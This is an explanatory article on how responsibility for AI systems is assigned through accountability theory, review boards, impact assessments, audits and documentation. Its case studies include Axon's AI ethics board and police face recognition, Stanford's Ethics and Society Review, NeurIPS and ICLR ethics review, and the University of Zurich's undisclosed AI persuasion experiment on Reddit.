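# Assigning responsibility for AI systems through review boards, certification and documentation

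## What it means to make someone responsible for an AI system

Assigning responsibility for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deciding who must do which part of the work, who must explain the result when something goes wrong, and who must pay. Companies, universities and governments try to do this with review boards, impact assessments, audits, certificates, documentation and logs. They need these tools because an AI system usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone.

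Suppose a 54-year-old payroll clerk applies for a job she could do well, and a screening tool ranks her too low for anyone to read her application. Five parties contributed to this, though none of them decided to turn away older clerks. A data supplier sold records of past hires, few of whom were over fifty. A model developer trained a scoring model on those records and kept the version with the best overall accuracy. A software vendor put the model into a recruitment product with a default cut-off score. An employer bought the product and kept the default cut-off. A recruiter reviewed the shortlist and rejected everyone else.

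The clerk is fictional, but a similar dispute is already in court. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday must face the claims even though the jobs were at other companies (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, June 2026). This lets the case go ahead but does not settle whether the software discriminated.

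### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility for a task is the duty to carry it out. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

In the clerk's case, responsibility, accountability and liability could each fall to a different party. Suppose the contracts assign the model developer to test whether scores differ by age, and the developer skips the test. The developer has failed in its responsibility, but the clerk has never heard of it, so she complains to the employer. A discrimination agency can make the employer explain its hiring, so the employer is accountable for a test it was never assigned to run. A court might then hold the vendor liable and order it to pay.

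Philosophers disagree about whether that middle step is fair. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes a prominent view that nobody can be accountable for something without also being responsible for it. On another view, held by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, responsibility is enough to make someone accountable but isn't required, so people can owe an account for what their subordinate, pet or machine has done. Under the stricter view, the employer could excuse itself by showing that it had no part in testing the model, and every buyer of software could do the same.

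Liability is easier to separate from accountability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues write that accountable parties step forward to answer for the harm, while liable parties step forward to compensate the victim. Under strict liability, a party must pay even without proof of fault. Cooper and colleagues favour it for harms with many contributors, because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. But a company can pay without anyone finding out what happened. *LAAF* (2026), a review by Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues of research on accountability for large language models (the kind behind chatbots), calls liability without accountability "punishment without proof". Strict liability would get the clerk some money and give the vendor a reason to be careful, but she would not learn from it why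 the tool ranked her where it did.

### Many hands, and other ways of losing the culprit

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible for an outcome when many people or organisations contributed to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem among public officials in 1980. It is still easiest to see in government, where committees draft a policy, officials amend it, and some of the people involved leave before it takes effect. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of how to hold European institutions to account, writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

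Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and returned to it with Cooper and other colleagues in the 2022 paper. She found many hands at four levels. No one person at a company answers for every decision about its software. Separate teams, often at separate firms, write the parts. The programs depend on other programs, and on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning involves even more people, as Cooper and colleagues show by describing how developers make a model. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, others train many versions and select one, and others monitor it in use. Bias can enter with the data and grow during selection. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained, which itself took many people to make.

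Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address. Lechterman is less hopeful and distinguishes two cases. In the first, nobody recorded who did what, and better record-keeping would help. In the second, the causal chain is so long or convoluted that no record could separate the contributions. Documents and logs cannot resolve the second case, so somebody has to decide in advance who will answer for the harm.

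Bovens lists four ways of deciding:

- Treat the whole organisation as the one that answers, as courts often do.
- Make the person at the top answer to outsiders, and leave that person to call subordinates to account.
- Pick any member and hold that person accountable for the whole.
- Judge each person by what he or she actually contributed.

Bovens thinks the last of these, judging people by their contributions, is the most morally adequate. He finds the third hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt, except in small bodies such as cabinets. But judging people by their contributions requires the most evidence, which the clerk lacks. Bovens was also writing about contributors who share an employer, and the clerk's five parties do not. Holding "the organisation" answerable therefore leaves open which organisation that is.

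Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability, one of which is many hands. Another is the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. A third is blaming the computer, which lets people overlook the humans behind it. The last is ownership without liability, where software firms claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim liability for the damage those products cause.

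Machine learning makes it easier to blame bugs or the computer, because every statistical model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say that the miss falls within the expected error rate. If a critic rejects that excuse for an individual patient, the developers can call the miss a bug. In both cases, they leave out the fact that people chose the model, the data and the acceptable error rate. Still, these excuses do not always work. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists worked to find and correct unfairness in discriminatory models, though they could have excused it in the same way.

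Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Lechterman reports an opposing argument by Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders that an AI system can itself be accountable, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Nissenbaum's comparison seems the better guide here, because deleting the scoring model would protect later applicants but leave the clerk with no one to question.

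### The nearest human

A person who had little control over a system can also be blamed for its failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system. Elish opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the safety driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

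Elish develops the idea most fully through the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong, but objects that people were blamed for being close to the accident rather than for how much control they had.

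In the hiring case, the recruiter is in that position. The rejection carries the recruiter's name, although the recruiter saw only a shortlist and may never have seen the clerk's application. A vendor whose terms state that the customer makes every final decision creates a crumple zone by contract. A commentary on AIhub adds that people in this position also make the unnoticed corrections that prevent most failures, and that the AI gets the credit for being reliable. If nobody counts how often a recruiter rescues good candidates from the reject pile, the tool looks better than it is.

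### An actor and a forum

Accountability requires identifying the right party and ensuring that someone can call that party to account. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

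Scholars disagree about that last condition, and some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal punishments, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman often has no power to punish but still wins redress, and an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it.

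Transparency and consultation before a decision both fail this test, though people often call them accountability. Transparency isn't enough because a company can publish a document that no particular forum ever examines. Consultation comes too early because accountability, for Bovens, concerns past conduct. He grants that people behave differently when they expect hard questions later, which is the main reason to think that paperwork done in advance could work.

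Bovens had public bodies in mind, where a minister always answers to a parliament. A software vendor has no such permanent forum, so when the Ada Lovelace Institute applies the same definition to AI developers in *Ethics and accountability in practice*, it first has to ask who the actors and forums are.

### The instruments

Six instruments recur in attempts to supply the missing parts.

- A review board is a group that examines AI projects before or during their use and advises on them or decides whether they may proceed. It acts mainly before harm, and a board that can only advise depends on someone choosing to listen.
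- An impact assessment is a structured questionnaire or report on a system's likely effects. Staff complete it before anyone uses the system, so it captures what they expected and not what happened.
- Model documentation describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails, either briefly in a model card or at length in a system card, which also covers the safeguards of a released model. Developers write it before harm, and investigators can compare it with events afterwards.
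- An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Auditors can work before or after harm, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.
- Certification is a written statement by a third party, meaning an examiner that is neither the organisation under examination nor its customer, that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. It normally comes before harm, and buyers rely on it when they cannot inspect the thing themselves.
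- An audit trail is a record, in time order, from which an investigator can reconstruct a system's actions and the human decisions behind them. It builds up while people use the system and becomes valuable after harm.

There is less evidence about how well review boards, certification and documentation work than their popularity might suggest. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring how well they worked.

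### Four questions for any instrument

Bovens's definition and Nissenbaum's barriers suggest four questions about each instrument: who, by name, must answer, what record must exist, who can check that record and with what access, and what happens after a failure.

The clerk can see only the recruiter's name. A better arrangement would be to name an organisation responsible for each stage and a person within it. EU law partly does this by dividing duties between the provider (here the vendor), which places a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer (here the employer), which uses it in its own work.

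The record the clerk holds is a rejection email. Chaturvedi and colleagues match each kind of party to the records that others can use to hold it answerable, and their scheme fits the hiring case fairly well.

| Party | Records | What they could settle for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model card, evaluation reports | Whether anyone compared scores by age |
| Software vendor | Application logs, design rationale | Which version scored her, and why the cut-off stood where it did |
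| Employer | Policy, allocation of roles, audit trails | Who approved the tool and who could overrule it |
| Recruiter | Review records, sign-off | Whether a person opened her application |

Their scheme has no separate row for the data supplier and counts training data among the model provider's contributions. If the developer kept no record of where the data came from, the account of who was responsible leaves out the supplier. The date of a test also matters, because providers update models after release. An examiner who tests the tool in June may be testing a different version from the one that scored the clerk in March.

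Access is harder because one rejection is almost no evidence about age bias, which shows up only in a comparison across many applicants. The employer can compare its own applicants, and the vendor may be able to compare those of all its customers, but the clerk cannot compare any. Cooper and colleagues note that vendors have also refused access to independent auditors, citing trade secrets. Even an auditor with full access needs a standard to apply, and Lechterman argues that accountability cannot supply one. People still disagree about whether an AI system must work against existing inequalities or only avoid deepening them, so an auditor could pass the clerk's tool under one standard and fail it under the other.

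So far, the failure has harmed only the clerk. The employer filled the post, and the vendor kept its customer. She could sue, and a judge could order the parties to hand over records they wouldn't show her voluntarily, but going to court is slow. About three years after Mobley first sued Workday, news reports said the company must face the California claims.

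## Axon's AI ethics board and police face recognition

In April 2018 Axon Enterprise set up a review board of outsiders to advise it on AI products before they reached the police. Axon makes the Taser, an electroshock weapon, and is the dominant supplier of body cameras to US police. At the time, the company was considering adding face recognition to those cameras, as Segarra reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (2018).

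More than 40 groups objected. One of them, the digital-rights group EFF, published the principles the groups wanted the board to adopt. The first was that some products are "categorically unethical to deploy". Axon had invited people from civil-liberties and racial-justice organisations to join the board, but most declined.

### The 2019 report on face recognition

By 2019 Axon's AI ethics board had eleven members, from fields including computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties. The board concluded in its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The members wanted far greater accuracy, and equal performance across races, ethnicities and genders, before reconsidering. They had not decided whether its use on body cameras could ever be justified.

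The board also preferred not to talk about "accuracy" as a single number. It asked instead for the false positive rate (how often the software matches a stranger to the watch list) and the false negative rate (how often it misses someone who is on it). The distinction matters a lot for a camera that scans passers-by. Suppose the cameras pick up 10,000 faces in a day, two of them belonging to people on the list. The software finds both but wrongly matches one stranger in every thousand. A salesperson could truthfully call it 99.9% accurate, even though about ten of its twelve matches would be wrong.

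The board's members wanted evidence of a benefit before anyone discussed drawbacks, and they believed that no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. They asked Axon to commit not to develop any face-matching products, whether for cameras or for its online system for storing police evidence.

Axon announced on 27 June 2019 that it would keep face recognition off its cameras. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said the technology raised "serious ethical concerns", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the ethics board's meetings and research. Its *Axon AI Ethics Board* reports that the company agreed not to proceed with developing face-matching products "given the current state of the technology". The board intended to reconsider the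 question if the technology became more reliable and equitable, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. Both sides therefore understood the decision as a pause, and the plan for ending it depended on the board still existing.

### Armed drones and nine resignations

Axon later brought the board a plan for drones that carry Tasers. The members spent more than a year on it, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. In spring 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police could use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need and started on a public report.

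A few weeks later, a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than ten days after the shooting, Smith announced that Axon had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The company would station the drones in schools and other public places, surround those places with live-streaming cameras, and use AI surveillance to activate the drones. The board had never considered this use. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the members, which the board's operating principles required.

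Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role as advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They would not accept that Axon had bypassed its promise to consult them to propose the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years. Eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the four who had supported it also resigned.

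Axon then paused the drone programme. In April 2023, however, its leaders wrote that they saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and that July the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Axon had still not shipped a Taser drone to any customer, according to its annual report for 2022–2023.

In September 2022, Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of community leaders, campaigners and academics from the US and Britain. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the council as independent, but limits its reviews to a small number of early-stage products each year. The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council. In 2023, its reporters asked to interview council members but were refused, and they could not find the council's operating principles on Axon's website. Axon's staff page credits a former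 Policing Project employee with managing the council, which it calls "external". Axon has published a year-end report on the council's work for 2023.

### The Edmonton trial

Axon returned to face recognition on 2 December 2025, when it announced a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the technology had become "significantly more accurate" and that Axon had continued laboratory research throughout the pause. That research is hard to reconcile with the 2019 agreement not to develop face-matching products. The board was not against all research, since it had asked Axon to invest in making the software work equally well for everyone, but it wanted that work done openly and with independent researchers.

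The trial began the next day. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, and the software ran whenever a camera was actively recording. Officers received no alerts during their shifts. Specially trained colleagues checked the possible matches later, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). One watch list included 6,341 people whom the police had flagged for reasons such as being violent, armed or likely to escape. A second added 724 people with warrants for serious crimes.

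Friedman objected to the trial, though not to pilots as such, in an Associated Press report that Ada Derana carried as *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). He wanted Axon to disclose the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy and to show a clear benefit, and he did not think a police force and its supplier should make the decision on their own. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. In 2019, the board had made equal performance across groups a condition for reconsidering face recognition.

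Smith replied that Edmonton was "not a launch" but "early-stage field research". This reasonably answers part of the objection, because with the alerts switched off, a false match could not send an officer towards the wrong person in the street. It answers the privacy concern less well, because the cameras still scanned people who had not agreed to take part. The police promised to delete the still images used for matching after the test, but kept the original video under their normal rules.

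Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, made a similar point on legal grounds. When public bodies in the province collect highly sensitive information, they must send her office a privacy impact assessment, a report on how a project will handle personal data. Her office received Edmonton's assessment on the day of the announcement. McLeod said that the police had started without her approval and that the law has "no exception" for pilots, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police answered that the regulations require them to submit an assessment, not to wait for comments on it. McLeod warned that the trial might end before she finished her review.

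It probably did. The police had planned to stop at the end of December. After a "critical fault" prevented any matching for a week, they asked for three more weeks, and it is unclear whether they got them. McLeod was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). By then, documents obtained by the broadcaster CBC had also raised concern about wording that could let the parties share sensitive data.

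The documents also showed that the Israeli company Corsight AI supplied the matching software. Axon had declined to name the supplier in December, so for the first four months the public did not know that Corsight was involved. A wrong match in Edmonton could come from Corsight's algorithm, Axon's camera or the police's own list of faces, which is another example of the problem of many hands.

The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had looked at the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection, because it was only a test. Its chair, Ben Henderson, told CBC that he expected a report from the police before they went any further, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The trial had ended with no published result and no decision on wider use. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's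 Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which Henderson disputes. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) quotes her calling it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had observed in Canada.

### What the board could and could not do

Anyone who sets up an ethics board has to decide on its responsibilities, structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. Axon conceded a lot to its board on some of these and nothing on others.

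The board's job was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products". It had neither the time nor the expertise to examine everything Axon sold, so it concentrated on AI products still in development. The members got only a short briefing on the Taser 7, for example. They could raise matters nobody had asked about, and often did. Axon at first said it could not dictate how police used its products. The board repeatedly objected and urged the company to design products that are hard to misuse and easy to audit.

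The board's members were outsiders supported by the Policing Project, but their independence rested on operating principles that were promises from Axon. One promise was to involve the board at the earliest possible stage of a new product. The members said Axon at first kept these promises so carefully that its disclosures used up meeting time. When Smith broke one of them in 2022, the board could not enforce it.

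Axon chose the board's first members, after consulting some of them about others. The board then suggested and ratified later members. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, up to $15,000 in total. The votes and resignations of 2022 suggest that the money did not keep members quiet, even though a company can expect mild criticism from critics it picks and pays.

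The board's best resource was its access to information. Axon's engineers and product managers gave detailed answers to members' detailed questions, and Smith regularly came to meetings. In return, members signed limited non-disclosure agreements, which some civil-rights advocates cited as a reason for staying away from the board. Members could discuss a technology freely once Axon had made it public, but the details of any technology Axon dropped stayed confidential, so outsiders cannot count the products the board may have stopped.

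Publishing reports gave the board some leverage of its own. At the launch Axon had promised one or two public reports a year, and the Policing Project lists three: the one on face recognition, one from October 2019 calling for regulation of licence-plate readers, and a review of 2020. The fourth, on drones, had barely begun when Smith made his announcement. The former members published their findings themselves in January 2023. They recommended that police get approval from local lawmakers before using armed drones, and that a human make every decision to use force.

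The board's decisions did not bind Axon, so the board had less power than reviewers who can withhold money from a project, as some university boards can. Its members could question and judge Axon, as the forum does in Bovens's definition of accountability, but the only consequence they could impose was resigning. Their resignations led Axon to pause the drones, but also left the company free to choose a more limited council. In 2025, the people who had set the conditions for face recognition were no longer there to say whether Axon had met them.

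In 2019 Google announced an outside board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, but closed it little more than a week later, too soon to test any of this. Nearly 2,500 employees had signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment. Several experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* faulted Google for not explaining how it chose the members or what power they would have. Another complaint was that four meetings a year were too few to influence fast-moving work. Axon's board influenced products with only two full meetings a year, though its face recognition subcommittee also held calls in between. Access to the engineers and a clear question to answer probably mattered more than the number of meetings.

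### Review boards inside organisations

Most review of AI happens out of public view, among an organisation's own staff. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who build, study or evaluate AI and data tools. Eight of them, including all the interviewees from health care and finance, worked with an algorithm review board, their term for an internal committee that oversees the development and use of algorithms.

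| Sector | Who sits on the board | What it reviews | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, people from industry and nonprofits | Projects according to risk | None |
| Technology | At least one technical and one sociotechnical expert | Documentation | None |
| Health | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist | Everything | Majority vote |
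| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician, an operational leader, others as needed | Everything | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | Clinicians | Projects in development, on request | None |
| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, in more depth where risk is higher | Consensus |

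Five of the eight boards could stop a project, a power Axon's board never had. All five were in health or finance, where regulators have long expected firms to check their models and treatments. Approval could be almost immediate for a low-risk model at one financial firm, but could take more than a year for a tool that worked with patients' electronic records at one health organisation.

When Hadley and colleagues asked what made this kind of governance succeed, ten interviewees mentioned fitting it into checks the organisation already ran, such as risk management or legal audit. Six named support from leaders, which three considered the most important factor. The most common obstacle was the tension with profit, which thirteen raised. Some said their organisations put fast deployment ahead of ethics.

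The study is better evidence of how boards operate than of whether they prevent harm. Its findings about what works are opinions from a small group, whom the researchers recruited partly at a conference on fairness and through personal contacts. No interviewee could give a threshold for success. Boards counted reviews, approvals and overdue findings, and one interviewee suggested the absence of lawsuits as a measure.

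Four interviewees described organisations where one person, such as a chief AI officer, had the power to approve algorithms. They valued the speed and the clear responsibility. Interviewees still tended to prefer a committee, because one person may know too little, have a conflict of interest or leave. But when a committee approves a harmful tool by consensus, it is harder to tell who is responsible, unless someone is named as accountable for the decision.

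### Cover for the company?

Critics say ethics boards let a company look careful while it does what it wants. Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed raised the same worry about internal governance in general. Axon's board is a reasonable test of this criticism because it had real access and a record of specific advice.

The board's members credited it with getting Axon to keep face recognition off its products, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and support legislation to control licence-plate readers. Some of this is the board's own account of its influence, and civil-liberties campaigners were also pressing Axon on face recognition. Still, in 2019 Axon gave the board's review as its reason for holding back on face recognition, when by Smith's account no other company in the industry had yet done so. The board did not exist only for show, since its review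 led Axon to give up a product that, as Smith later wrote, police agencies wanted.

The charge fits the later years better. By 2023 Axon appeared to have removed the board's reports and recommendations from its website, although the Policing Project kept copies. The Edmonton trial set aside the board's best-known advice, yet in the post announcing the trial, Smith still drew credit from that advice by citing Axon's "practice of pausing when appropriate" as a reason to trust the company with face recognition.

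Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because companies can always let profit override ethics. Edmonton had a law, but the police turned on the cameras while the commissioner was still reading their assessment.

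## Ethics review of AI research at Stanford, NeurIPS and Zurich

Unlike Axon's advisers, institutional review boards (IRBs) at American universities have long had the power to block research on people. Researchers cannot collect data until the board approves their plan. The system grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to watch the disease progress. Board members check that researchers keep the risks to participants low and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits. They can approve a plan, return it with comments or, rarely, reject it.

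Much AI research never comes before an institutional review board. Under a definition that the National Academies trace to 1981, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either identifiable private information or data from intervening or interacting with them. A team that trains a face-recognition model on public photographs may obtain neither, in which case its project has no human subjects, even if police later use the model on millions of people.

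Even when a board reviews a project, under US rules it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This probably stops boards from blocking a study because they dislike what politicians might do with the results, but it also excludes most of what worries people about AI. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also try to minimise risks to living people whom a study may endanger without enrolling them. That could protect a pedestrian near a self-driving car during a test, but not a driver who later loses a job because of the finished product.

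### Stanford ties the review to the grant

Stanford University built a separate process, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), for the risks that IRBs leave out. No law requires it. Its force comes from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, which does not release a research grant until the review is complete. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process they designed:

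1. The researchers submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to a panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panellists comment on each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the hardest cases.
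3. All the researchers receive the comments, and some must reply. The panel's chairs continue the exchange by email or in a meeting. They can recommend against funding, but only as a last resort.
4. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

The organisers added the part about principles and design after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Ordinary funders give applicants even less reason to be frank about harm. Many ask about a project's impact, but their wording tends to focus on public benefit (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*).

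One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel worried that software rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to work with experts in educational equity and to assume that a teacher would always be in the room. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to monitor staff. The team's reply covered data protection but not what might happen once someone sold the technology. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper from the project. This seems a weak safeguard, because an employer can buy the sensor without reading the papers.

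In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a reply on 16 (39%): all six large grants and ten of the 35 smaller "seed" grants. It eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and heard back from 23 projects. Of those who responded, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, compared with 67% of those who had to reply to the panel. All were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those whose projects had passed on the first attempt would do so only if they had to. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made. One had rethought the project's main research question to put privacy first.

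Those four changes are better evidence than the 58%, because the researchers had to say what was different. Still, the organisers were evaluating their own programme, though they brought in outsiders for the interviews. Some researchers had applied partly because of the ethics review, so they may have been easier to persuade than most. The interviews ended in February 2021, too early to show whether teams kept their promises, but the organisers planned to check on projects through the annual grant reports.

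Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals, still includes the ESR statement and panel, and the institute counts the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria. In the first year, researchers asked for examples and more specific questions, and applicants now get instructions and a template. Researchers have also asked the panel to look at projects outside the grant process, and its organisers have begun extending it to other areas of engineering and technology, according to The Stanford Daily. The organisers had five years of experience when they advised the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, in Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (November 2024).

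### NeurIPS reviews the finished paper

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a major venue for AI research, reviews work at a much later stage. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. It then moved to a checklist for authors and a separate group of ethics reviewers, who look at papers that raise concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 the conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted several others. The conference still had a checklist in 2026.

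A single rejection does not show that the process failed, since authors may have fixed problems to get their papers accepted. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if the authors agree. Nishi and colleagues therefore studied a similar conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes every submission with its reviews. Reviewers there can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. They flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

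Of the 2,498 papers flagged over those years, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors, for whatever reason. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 of them and compared each with the original.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
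| A change to methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 teams that changed their research made changes such as removing personal identifiers, adding safety tests or obtaining consent. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers to find out why the other teams had not changed theirs. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper had been rejected and they were writing for new reviewers. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview called peer review "really about an editorial process".

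Not all of the 83% who left their methods unchanged were wrong to do so, because a single reviewer can misunderstand a paper. The sample also leaves out projects that authors abandoned after a flag, and accepted papers, whose authors had to satisfy the reviewers. The study does show that reviewers lose most of their influence once a paper is rejected. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, and that conferences review the ethics of a project before its authors run the experiments.

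### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) describes an AI experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. They used r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reports that their accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that have changed their view.

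The forum bans AI-generated comments, and the researchers told neither its users nor its moderators about the experiment. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers also used an AI model to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, to make the replies more persuasive. Their instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows.

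This was clearly research on people, and an ethics committee in the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed it in advance. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers then ran the study in secret and broke the platform's rules.

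The committee had no power to stop the researchers. A University of Zurich spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding", and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The committee's rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), are consistent with this. The committee examines a project when its leader applies, and gives a positive, negative or conditionally positive opinion. The rules contain no penalty for ignoring that opinion.

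The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, and that telling users about the study would have made it impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The moderators replied that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on its users.

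The researchers were right that a downloaded copy of the forum cannot show whether a real person changes their mind. US boards can also waive consent for some low-risk studies that would be impracticable if it were required. But the board makes that decision, and in Zurich the researchers made it themselves. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that participants have to be informed about a study's risks, even low ones. The study also risked harming the forum, which depends on users trusting that they are arguing with people.

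The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the study, saying the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also said the committee had no authority to block publication. Reddit's chief lawyer then announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. Faced with outrage and the threat of legal action, the researchers decided not to publish.

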